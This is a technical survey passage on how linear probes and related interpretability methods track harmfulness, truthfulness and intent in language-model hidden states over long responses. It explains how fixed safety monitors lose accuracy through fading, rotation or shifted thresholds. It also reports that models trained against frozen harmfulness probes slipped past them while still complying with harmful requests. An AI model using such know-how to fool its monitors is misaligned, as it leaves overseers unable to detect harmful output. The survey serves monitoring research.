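# How internal representations of a response's character change over long generations

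## Reading a model's internal state while it writes

A large language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, it computes a series of vectors, which are long lists of numbers called hidden states or activations. These vectors carry information about the character of the whole response, such as whether it is harmful or true, or what task or role it serves. Researchers read this information with small classifiers called probes and a few related methods, and AI companies have begun to use probes as safety monitors.

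Many probes are trained on hidden states from a single position in the text. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) examines safety probes that read one hidden state, at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. If an operator kept such a probe running during the response, it would apply the same weights to the hidden state at the 2,000th response token and still return a number between 0 and 1. That number may no longer measure what it measured at the end of the prompt. The hidden states of harmful and harmless responses may have moved closer together (fading), they may now differ along another direction (rotation), or they may have swapped sides of the probe's decision boundary (reversal).

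*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the misuse probes Google runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model. The study covers only user input and leaves probes on the model's output to future work.

### How a model generates text

The model first splits the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each, its embedding. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist gives the sizes for one version of GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post: a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and 1,600 numbers in each vector. Every vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that model. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update and adds it on, so the vector at any layer is the embedding plus everything the layers so far have contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. With h(ℓ, t)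 for the hidden state at layer ℓ and token position t, and leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the update as

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + attention(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t).

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. At each layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position t with the key at each position s, up to and including t, by computing q(t)·k(s)/√d, where d is the number of entries in the query vector. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The model then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another learned matrix, and adds the result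 to the residual stream at t.

After the last layer, an output matrix W converts the final hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model samples a token from them. That token becomes the next input, goes through all the layers in its turn, and yields the probabilities for the token after it. The probability of a whole response Y to a prompt X, as *PrefillShare* (2026) writes it, is therefore a product with one factor per token:

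P(Y | X) = ∏ P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

At each step, the model reuses the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which are linear projections of the hidden states, instead of recomputing those positions. It adds one new pair per layer for each token. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of this storage, puts its size at roughly 320 KiB per token for a model with 70 billion parameters, so a 2,000-token response adds about 625 MiB.

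Attention runs only backwards, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt stays the same once computed, however the response develops. At each later token, the model starts from that token's embedding, which may represent only a comma, rather than from the previous token's hidden state. Any information about earlier text has to come through attention to stored keys and values. Even if harmfulness was readable at the end of the prompt, a probe can find it at a later token only if the model has retrieved that information or computed it again there.

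The hidden states of one response thus form a grid, with layers along one side and token positions along the other. The literature uses "depth" and "trajectory" for both directions. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) follows a harmfulness score up through the layers at the last prompt token. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score for harmful prompts is near zero in about the first eight layers and then climbs steadily. Here, the probe instead stays at one layer and moves along the text, and generation depth means the number of response tokens written so far.

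### Directions, projections and probes

Most of this research assumes that a property corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, so that a hidden state further along that direction represents more of the property. Barez and colleagues call this assumption a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples in which models represent things along curved surfaces or through interacting subspaces.

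The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. A researcher collects hidden states from harmful examples and from harmless ones, always at the same layer and the same kind of position, and takes the difference between the two means:

d = mean(h of harmful examples) − mean(h of harmless examples).

The difference-of-means direction, d, is the mean hidden state of one set of examples minus that of another, usually scaled to length 1. The projection of a new hidden state h onto d is the dot product h·d. In two dimensions, if the harmful examples average (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 1), then d is (1, 0) after scaling. A hidden state at (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5, which is on the harmful side of the midpoint at 2. Its second coordinate doesn't affect the projection. Some authors, including Mohammad and Bayazıt, also divide by the length of h. This matters when comparing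 distant tokens, because otherwise the projection changes when hidden states get longer, even if their direction stays the same.

A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. Its output is

σ(w·h + b),

where w is a vector of weights, b is an offset and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the outputs match the labels as well as they can. The weight vector is itself a direction, and apart from the offset and a scale factor the probe's score is a projection onto it. It need not be the same direction as the difference of means, since training will use any component that helps to separate the classes, including some that differ only slightly in their averages. Probes appeal as monitors because they cost so little: the model has computed the hidden states anyway. Kramár and colleagues put their best probes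 at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of asking a language model to judge the same input, with comparable accuracy. Their probes combine the readings from all the input tokens into one score, a step known as pooling, and raise a flag if the score passes a threshold.

The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one:

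AUROC = P(score of a positive > score of a negative),

with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.2 means that the probe separates the classes as well as one at 0.8 but has them the wrong way round. AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, so it does not change if every score rises by the same amount, whereas a monitor with a fixed threshold would start raising false alarms.

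### The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and steering

The logit lens needs no labels. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the stack and puts it through the model's own output layer as if the remaining layers did not exist:

softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ, t))),

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, a kind of provisional guess at the next token. In one of nostalgebraist's examples GPT-2 reads a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". It correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word reaches the top of the list only in the very last layers.

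Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the method unreliable on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. They think this happens because layers represent the same features differently, so the output matrix decodes the earlier layers incorrectly. They call this "representational drift", meaning drift across layers. Their tuned lens corrects for it with a learned matrix A and offset c for each layer, applied before the output layer: softmax(W · norm(A·h + c)). Training adjusts A and c so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. Barez and colleagues also describe a 2026 method, the Jacobian lens, which uses the average effect of a small change in one hidden state on the final-layer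 states at that position and all later ones. It comes closer to showing what a state makes the model likely to write later.

A lens can reveal something no one thought to look for, such as an apology that appears in the middle layers before the model writes it, whereas a probe scores only the property its labels define. But a lens shows candidates for the next token, so it doesn't directly show whether the text is harmful or false. Halfway through a set of dangerous instructions, the next token may well be "the", and a lens will then show "the" and other likely tokens. A probe can still separate dangerous text from safe text at that point if the hidden state encodes the difference.

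Sparse autoencoders also do without labels. An encoder turns the hidden state h into a much longer list z of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder D rebuilds h from that list. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many active features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly, give it a name, and can follow its activation from token to token.

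In activation steering, the experimenter changes the hidden state h instead of only reading it. While the model runs, they replace h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α is a scaling factor, and watch whether the output changes.

### Harmfulness, truthfulness and task intent

Harmfulness is the most studied of these properties. For years researchers commonly treated it as the same thing as refusal, since models refuse most harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by examining harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They read hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few tokens later, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, the hidden states grouped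 by harmfulness, with accepted harmful requests close to other harmful requests and refused harmless requests close to other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, with accepted harmful requests close to accepted harmless ones and refused harmless requests close to refused harmful ones.

The directions at the two positions also differ. In Llama 2 their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is only around 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so this kind of steering cannot show that the directions have different functions. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The model answered "No" for a request about baking a cake. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to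 "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction did not change it. For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction thus pushed the answer towards "No" whatever the request, which fits a signal for refusal-like words better than a judgement of harm. A reader of the researchers' post objected that answering "No" is not refusing. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction's name describes its function, and that it may only make refusal tokens more likely.

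This matters for any probe trained at the end of the prompt. If the model refuses every harmful training example and accepts every harmless one, the labels fit refusal exactly as well as they fit harmfulness, and refusal may be the stronger signal at that position. The harmfulness direction also varies between categories of risk, and Zhao and colleagues found that it varies more than the refusal direction does. The post *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that in the open model Olmo 3 7B, the directions for subcategories of harm occupy a shared space but don't converge on a single direction.

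Truthfulness here means whether what the response states is true. Researchers fit probes for it on statements known to be true or false. A request can be harmful before the model writes anything, but truthfulness depends on the answer, so a truthfulness probe at the end of the prompt can only predict whether the answer will be true.

Task intent is what the model is working towards, and persona is the character in which it writes. LatentQA trains a second model to answer questions about a target model's hidden state. One of its training instructions tells the target model to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply, and the method assumes that the hidden state at the instruction's final full stop already encodes that manner. Barez and colleagues warn that such a system may answer well by reconstructing the prompt rather than reading the model's intentions. This problem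 is specific to instructed behaviour, where the model can attend to the words of the instruction throughout the response.

### Correlation and use

A probe can predict a property well even if the model doesn't use that property or the hidden state doesn't contain it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this to the disconnect between the probe and the model. Training a probe shows what can be extracted from a hidden state, but the model's later layers may extract something else. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment on hidden states constructed to lack the concept being tested. When the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, the probe's accuracy was about 50 percent, which is chance. The accuracy rose with the correlation because the probe was using features of the main task.

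Interventions give better evidence of use. Besides steering, researchers can delete the component along the probe's direction,

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Neither test is conclusive. If nothing changes, the model may hold the same information in a second form, and a change after steering may come about through a path that plays no part in normal operation.

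A monitor can rely on a signal that only correlates with what it is meant to detect, provided the correlation holds wherever the monitor runs. An impending refusal correlates strongly with harm at the end of a prompt, but it may be useless for detecting harm two thousand tokens into a response that the model did not refuse.

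## Telling a fading signal from a rotated one

Suppose a probe separates harmful from harmless responses well at the first response token and poorly at the 500th. The signal may have faded or rotated, and the probe's AUROC can be the same in both cases. A new linear probe trained at the same layer on tokens from the later position will find the signal if it has rotated, but will do no better than the old probe if it has faded.

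### Strength, angle and shift

A simple model makes the difference precise. At generation depth t, the hidden states of harmful responses scatter around one mean and those of harmless responses around another:

harmful mean = mₜ + ½sₜuₜ,  harmless mean = mₜ − ½sₜuₜ.

Here mₜ is the midpoint between the two class means, uₜ is the unit vector pointing from the harmless mean to the harmful one, and sₜ, the signal strength, is the distance between the means. The scatter around each mean is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction.

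A frozen probe from depth 0 projects every later hidden state onto u₀. If uₜ has turned away from u₀ by an angle θₜ, the two means are only sₜ cos θₜ apart on that projection, while the spread of each class is still σ. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one is then Gaussian with mean sₜ cos θₜ and standard deviation σ√2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

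AUROC = Φ(sₜ cos θₜ / (σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A refitted probe uses uₜ itself, so the cosine drops out and its AUROC is Φ(sₜ / (σ√2)).

When the signal's strength is 3σ, the frozen probe's AUROC is 0.98 without rotation, 0.96 after a rotation of 35 degrees, and 0.86 after 60 degrees. Halving the strength without rotation also gives 0.86, because cos 60° is one half. Refitting the probe restores the AUROC to 0.98 after the 60-degree rotation but leaves it at 0.86 after the halving. Beyond 90 degrees the cosine is negative, so the AUROC drops below 0.5. This kind of reversal can happen to a model's representation of truth over a conversation.

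A shift common to both classes leaves AUROC unchanged, because the midpoint mₜ does not appear in the formula, but it can make a fixed threshold unreliable. With the threshold midway between class means 3σ apart, 7% of harmless responses score above it. If both classes shift upward by 1.5σ, the harmless mean is at the threshold and the false alarm rate rises to 50%. A downward shift of the same size reduces false alarms to nearly zero but cuts the share of harmful responses caught from 93% to 50%.

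| Change after training | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, refitted probe | Harmful flagged at old threshold | Harmless flagged at old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 93% | 7% |
| Strength halves | 0.86 | 0.86 | 77% | 23% |
| Direction turns by 60° | 0.86 | 0.98 | 77% | 23% |
| Direction reverses | 0.02 | 0.98 | 7% | 93% |
| Both classes shift up by 1.5σ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 99.9% | 50% |

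Real changes mix these cases, and real noise is not equal in all directions. If the noise grows along u₀, a frozen probe gets worse even though the class means have not moved. A refitted probe can recover some of the loss by giving more weight to less noisy directions, which looks like rotation. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning on a coding task, a frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. The paper concludes that the frozen probe had become less compatible with the model, and states that it does not separate the change into rotation and loss of information.

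### A measured rotation of 35 degrees

The formula can be too pessimistic. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned from the base on DeepSeek-R1 outputs. The prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words (killing a Python process, killing a person). The difference-of-means direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees between base and successor, but the probes' AUROC, between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

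In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B family, the direction turned by 34.9 degrees under distillation, and a probe refitted on the distilled model scored 0.881. The formula therefore predicts 0.83 for the frozen probe, but the probe scored 0.875. Across the four distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine of the angle predicts. This is probably because a trained probe's weights don't lie exactly along the difference of means. Any part of the rotation perpendicular to those weights leaves the score unchanged. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory because it rests on four model families.

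The angle is also weak evidence of a change specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts. These rotations are all between models at a fixed position, but they still give a useful scale for rotations along a response. An angle of 35 degrees between the directions at two depths in the response does not show that a frozen probe has stopped working.

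The thresholds held up less well than the rankings. On a second set of prompts, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but harmful-sounding requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.042. A shift common to benign and harmful requests would produce this combination. Fine-tuning can also be used to cause such a shift deliberately. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), training models to satisfy frozen harmfulness probes moved their activations across the fixed boundary, but the models still complied with harmful requests, and newly fitted probes could still detect the harmfulness.

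### The grid of training and test positions

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brain recordings, where a classifier can often decode a stimulus for several hundred milliseconds while the underlying pattern of activity keeps changing. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, recommend training a classifier at every time point and testing each one at every other. For a language model, the entry in row i and column j of this grid is the AUROC of a probe trained at depth i and tested at depth j. Under the simple model it equals

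Φ(sⱼ cos θᵢⱼ / (σ√2)),

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the directions at the two depths.

If the signal only fades, all rows are alike and the values fall from left to right. If it rotates steadily, the diagonal stays high and the values drop with distance from it. If it reverses, some values away from the diagonal fall below 0.5. If it disappears and later returns in its original form, values are high where a probe trained in one period is tested in the other. A study that only refits a probe at each depth reports just the diagonal, which is not enough to tell a stable code from a series of different ones. In King and Dehaene's example, classifiers can detect listeners' surprise at an unexpected sound from about 100 to 400 milliseconds afterwards, but each classifier works only briefly around the time it was trained on. The later response to an unusual melody instead gave a square block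 of high values, meaning that one pattern persisted.

King and Dehaene prefer AUROC to accuracy for this grid, because a classifier tested at another time may put every case in the same class. A common shift can cause this, and an AUROC grid won't reveal it. They also warn that training on a strong signal and testing on a weak one works better than the reverse, since noisy training data give a poorer estimate of the direction. A failure to generalise shows a change in the code only if the noise is stable, an assumption that *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* states when it applies the method.

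A full grid is expensive for long responses. The cheapest useful part is the first row (the frozen probe) together with the diagonal (the refitted ones). Converting AUROC to a separation in units of noise,

d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

makes the comparison easier, because AUROC is compressed near 1. A frozen probe at 0.86 has a d′ of about 1.5 and a refitted one at 0.98 has a d′ of about 3. Their ratio of one half is the cosine of 60 degrees. If the angle measured directly between the two directions is very different, the noise is not round, or one of the directions is badly estimated.

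Position can matter more than any other factor in such comparisons. *Represented but misread* (2026) transferred probes for a text's authorship between base models and their post-trained versions. The probes lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at positions inside the text. They transferred only partially at the position where the model forms its answer, and hardly at all there for one model on one set of texts. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) randomly varied the extraction position for probes that estimate uncertainty about generated code. It found that the probes could transfer across positions and that late positions were the most informative.

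### Measuring angles and means

Angles between estimated directions are easy to overestimate. Suppose a researcher has 200 examples per class, hidden states with 4,096 equally noisy entries, and a true signal of length 3σ, where σ is the noise in each entry. The difference of the two sample means then contains a random error about 6.4σ long, about twice as long as the signal. Two directions estimated from separate samples would lie about 80 degrees apart even if the true direction had not moved. Hidden states vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the error is usually smaller, but a study should measure it. The simplest way is to split the examples at one depth in half, estimate a direction from each half, and report the angle between them as a baseline. When Tsatsos corrected for noise in this way, the cosines changed by no more than 0.03.

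The choice of direction matters too. Tsatsos found that the weights of separately trained probes agreed less (cosines of 0.67 to 0.77) than the differences of means did (0.82 to 0.86), and treats the former as lower bounds, because two regularised probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, compared both methods along reasoning traces. They trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles by search and backtracking, then estimated a direction for final-answer correctness at each type of position, such as an operator or a result. To summarise K such directions they used

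(K‖ū‖² − 1) / (K − 1),

where ū is the average of the K unit vectors. This works out to the average cosine over all pairs. Differences of means were the more stable choice in every part of the network.

Projecting both class means onto u₀ at each depth gives a gap and a midpoint. The gap is sₜ cos θₜ, and the movement of the midpoint is the common shift. The same plot should show the spread of each class, since a gap of 2 separates the classes less well if the noise has doubled. These curves are more useful than the AUROC to an operator choosing a threshold.

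### Survivorship and the text itself

Shorter responses drop out of the sample at greater depths. Refusals are usually short, so a sample of responses to harmful requests may be mostly refusals at depth 20 and entirely compliant answers at depth 500. A falling AUROC could then mean that the responses that were easy to classify have ended. The remedy is to follow one fixed set of responses, all at least as long as the greatest depth, and to report how many there are, though the finding then applies only to long responses. Nwadike and colleagues faced a related problem, because traces with many backtracking steps contributed more positions to their data. Their AUROC for final-answer correctness rose to about 0.94 by the end of a trace, and a rerun restricted to traces with at most eight backtracking steps gave nearly the same curve.

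Refitted probes also get worse when they have less training data. In the example with 200 examples per class, a difference-of-means probe would reach an AUROC of only about 0.82 on new data, although the best possible is 0.98. If fewer responses remain at greater depths, the resulting drop in probe performance will look like a fading signal, so every depth needs the same number of training examples.

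Mixing depths causes the opposite error. If harmful responses tend to be longer, their tokens come from later positions on average. In the extreme case where all harmful examples come from late tokens and all harmless ones from early tokens, a common shift of 1.5σ gives an AUROC of 0.86 even with no harmfulness signal, because the probe has learned to detect position. Comparing the classes at matched depths removes this error.

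The text of the response is harder to control for. After 300 tokens of instructions for making a weapon, the words alone show that the response is harmful, so a refitted probe that succeeds there may be detecting vocabulary. A classifier that sees only the text up to the same token provides a baseline. In Tsatsos's experiments on prompts, such a classifier reached 0.73 on XSTest, far below the probes, but on the second set of prompts it reached 0.64, close to the weakest probe's 0.67.

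A second control runs the same text through another model. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) did this with text from Qwen3-14B and OLMo3-7B-Think, tracking an alignment score for the hidden states token by token. When one model processed the other's text, the phases seen in the original model disappeared, so the words alone could not account for them. The strictest design puts identical text after harmful and harmless prompts, so any difference between the hidden states must come from the prompt.

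### How much one token matters

Even with all these controls, hidden states at neighbouring tokens differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the response's character. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) measured how far a hidden state turns when one letter is replaced with its neighbour on the keyboard, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the changed token, the state turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length stayed about the same. Within about ten tokens, the effect fell below 15% of its size at the changed token. For comparison, the final states of two different prompts in Llama were 34.6 degrees apart.

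These angles are between two versions of one hidden state, so in the simple model they are part of the noise, not values of θₜ. They show that comparing the single tokens at depths 100 and 500 may mostly reflect which words happen to be there. Averaging over a window of tokens, or comparing only tokens of the same kind, reduces this noise.

AUROC alone can also understate the effect of typos. David and colleagues trained a probe to detect malicious prompts at the last token of the user's message in Llama, then added about three common typing errors to each message, mostly near the end. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. When a more flexible classifier was used at the same token, its detection rate fell just as much, while probes that combined all the tokens of the message lost half a percentage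 point or less. Adding a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens and retraining the probe to read at the end of it reduced the loss to 0.6 points, because the effect of the typos had mostly faded by then.

Errors spread through the whole message were harder to repair. With a typo in every second word, a probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while the single-token probe lost 6.9. Probes that gave more weight to some tokens, or took the highest readings, lost just under 4 points. A change that persists through a response resembles this case more than a lone typo, so moving the readout position by a few tokens will not avoid it.

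### What changes with position in any text

Some changes with position happen regardless of what the text is about. The most abrupt is at the first token, whose hidden state in many models has a far larger norm than all the others because a few of its entries are enormous. This token is normally a start marker in front of the prompt, so it carries no information about the response, but it can dominate an average over positions or a plot of norm against position. Large entries occur elsewhere too. Tsatsos found that cosines between unscaled directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within one model family, depending on which prompts were held out. Tsatsos therefore divided each entry by its standard deviation in the base model before comparing directions.

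Slower changes continue throughout the text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B represent ordinary documents. At each position, they computed the average squared cosine similarity between pairs of hidden states from many texts. The reciprocal of that average is an effective number of dimensions, which equals k if the states spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. This number rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text.

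The measure does not subtract the average hidden state, so it would rise if a component shared by all texts became smaller, as well as if more dimensions became active. Either change matters for a frozen probe, because more active dimensions can add noise along the probe's direction, and a smaller shared component shifts the hidden states of all texts in the same way. Both changes can occur in harmless text, so a study needs the curves for harmless responses as well as the difference between the classes.

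Lubana and colleagues also compared each hidden state with those 5 to 20 tokens earlier, and found that the pattern of similarities changed with position in the text. A weighted sum of the previous 500 states captured up to 80% of a hidden state's variance. If variance were spread evenly over the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, 500 random directions would capture only about 12%, so the number of vectors alone doesn't explain the 80%. The study used existing documents, and a model's own responses may behave differently.

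### Separating slow from fast components

The strong dependence on context conflicts with the way sparse autoencoders learn their features. Their training objective treats each token separately. Lubana and colleagues show that minimising it is equivalent to finding the most probable features under the prior

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ ∏ₜ P(zₜ),

where zₜ is the list of feature activations at token t. Under this prior, the features at one token are independent of those at the next, and the expected number of active features is the same everywhere. The measurements contradict both assumptions. If the hidden states need more dimensions than the autoencoder's limit on active features allows, similar states can end up with different sets of active features. A researcher who sees a "harmful instructions" feature switch off at token 400 therefore can't conclude that the model has stopped representing the property.

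However, the prior is only a preference, so features can still be correlated. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found that after a feature activates in a standard autoencoder, later hidden states keep an elevated projection onto its direction. This projection decayed more slowly in natural documents than in sequences of sentences drawn from different documents. Its duration varied widely between features, so a single response can contain signals that fade at very different rates.

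Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues propose, splits each hidden state into two parts:

h(t) = predictable(t) + novel(t).

An attention mechanism builds the predictable part from the features of earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder encodes the rest, the novel part. Only the novel part has to be independent over time. To check the split, the researchers used a Fourier transform along the text to divide the hidden states of short stories into slowly and quickly varying parts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable features scored 0.75 against the slow part and 0.18 against the fast part, while the novel features scored 0.19 and 0.75. Standard autoencoders scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they mainly captured what changes from token to token. In stories with clear scene changes, the predictable features were similar within an event and differed between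 events.

Luo and colleagues let each feature learn its own timescale instead. In a Persistent SAE, feature j has a running state

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t),

where aⱼ(t) is its activation at the current token and λⱼ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state from these running states. With λⱼ = 0.9, half of an activation's contribution is gone after about 7 tokens. With 0.99 that takes about 69 tokens, and at the upper limit nearly 700. Most features turned out to be fast. They were relatively more active on nouns, while slow ones favoured punctuation and conjunctions, and the slowest features were enough to predict the subject of a passage nearly as well as features chosen with subject labels.

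This design adds about 16,000 parameters to a standard autoencoder, compared with about a billion for Temporal Feature Analysis. Luo and colleagues report that it reconstructs more accurately at an equal budget. Their most relevant test concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. They replayed records of agents at work through Gemma-2-2B, trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted text, and applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. Probes on fast features and on standard autoencoders did best at the start but then fell towards chance, while probes on slow features kept a clearer signal.

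Since these probes were frozen, the decline could be fading or rotation, and only probes refitted at each distance would separate the two. The success of the slow features is also ambiguous, because their running state stores earlier activations by construction and can preserve evidence of an injection after the model's own hidden states have lost it. Luo and colleagues suspect that both this stored evidence and renewed activation of the same features contribute. Either source is useful for monitoring, but the activations aⱼ(t) are better evidence of what the model still represents at a later token, because they depend only on the hidden state at that token.

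## How a property is carried from earlier tokens to later ones

An early hidden state can affect a later one in two ways. Through the cache route, the model stores keys and values computed from the early state, and later tokens attend to them. Through the text route, the early state helps determine which tokens the model writes, and these become input for everything after them. For example, if a response starts with "Sorry", later tokens can attend to whatever made the model refuse, but the model may also continue the refusal because the text so far is a refusal.

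### What each route predicts

A harmful prompt and a harmless one can lead to different hidden states later in the response in two ways. First, the model can attend to the prompt's cached keys and values, so the hidden states could differ even if the same text followed both prompts. This difference should shrink as the response grows, because the prompt becomes a smaller share of what the model can attend to. Second, the hidden states can differ because the responses themselves differ. This difference need not fade, since each new harmful sentence can renew it. The direction that separates the two sets of hidden states may also rotate, because the model may represent harmful text differently from a harmful request.

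Replaying a response separates the effects that come through its text from those that come through the cache. A researcher intervenes early, by changing the prompt or adding a steering vector to a few hidden states, and records the response. The model then processes the same response tokens without the intervention. Any difference between the two runs at later tokens must have come through the cache. If the intervention strongly changes free generation but the two runs differ little, most of its effect came through the text.

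Small cache effects can still have large consequences. If an intervention has a 1% chance of changing the sampled token at each step, it has a 99% chance of changing at least one of 500 tokens, and from the first change on, the text differs as well as the cache.

### Brief interventions with lasting effects

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only one or five hidden states, starting at the last prompt token, and then let the model write without further steering. They tested this method, called Prefix Steering, on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, for safety, sentiment, politeness and two formatting rules for final answers to maths problems. It often kept much of the control that steering at every token gives, and reduced the models' general accuracy less. In one example, steering the last prompt token alone made OLMo 3 7B begin with "Sorry"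 and go on to refuse.

These experiments show that an early change can cause late behaviour, but they do not show how the effect reaches the later tokens. The generated text is an obvious explanation for the refusal. It is a less obvious one for the formatting tasks, because the model reasons at length before it writes the answer and that reasoning need not reveal the format, although it could. Zhu and Zhu state that their results do not distinguish a lasting internal state from an effect carried by the generated tokens.

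Their mathematical analysis shows how the cache could do it. Steering a token changes its value and its key, and the key affects how much attention the token receives. Under certain conditions, adding the right vector to one existing token changes the output of an attention head exactly as an extra prompt token would. Strong steering at one position can also stand in for weak steering at many. If a researcher adds λr at every position in a set S, the matching strength at a single position j is

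β = λ · (Σ_{i∈S} aᵢ) / aⱼ,

where aᵢ is the attention weight on position i. The match is exact if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. Both results hold the rest of the context fixed, which free generation does not.

*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that edits the stored keys and values once, right after the model has processed the prompt. At first, the edit can affect the response only through attention to the cache. Once it has changed a word, that word can also carry the effect to later tokens.

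### Replays of identical text

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) provides the most direct test. Its method shortens the reasoning of Qwen3 models by adding a fixed vector at paragraph breaks to discourage the model from rechecking its work. Vitenko took 789 answers that Qwen3-1.7B had written under this steering, 1.93 million tokens in total, and ran the model over each answer twice, once with the vector at the breaks and once without it.

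About 1% of the tokens came right after a steered break, and the vector changed their probabilities by a median factor of 793. It could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median ratio between the probabilities with and without the vector was 1.00, 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2, and only 30 exceeded 10.

This is causal evidence that the edited states in the cache hardly influenced what came later. The result may not apply to every property. The vector acts on a decision the model makes at the next token, so retrieving it at later tokens would be of little use. The test also compares output probabilities, and a probe might find differences in the hidden states that barely affect the next word.

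In an earlier test on 120 questions, Vitenko steered at every paragraph break and counted the paragraphs that opened with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". Among the 6th to 10th paragraphs, the share was 41.8% without steering and 0.4% with it. Among the 31st to 50th, it was 46.8% without steering, 0.0% with it, and 43.1% with a random vector of the same length. The effect of steering did not fade over a long answer, which suggests that the direction kept its function throughout the response. Some rotation could have gone unnoticed, because the added vector was as long as the hidden state. The test also doesn't show that a single early edit lasts, because Vitenko added the vector again at each break.

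Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a much stronger cache effect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the hidden state at the token where this bit was written so that it represented the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged.

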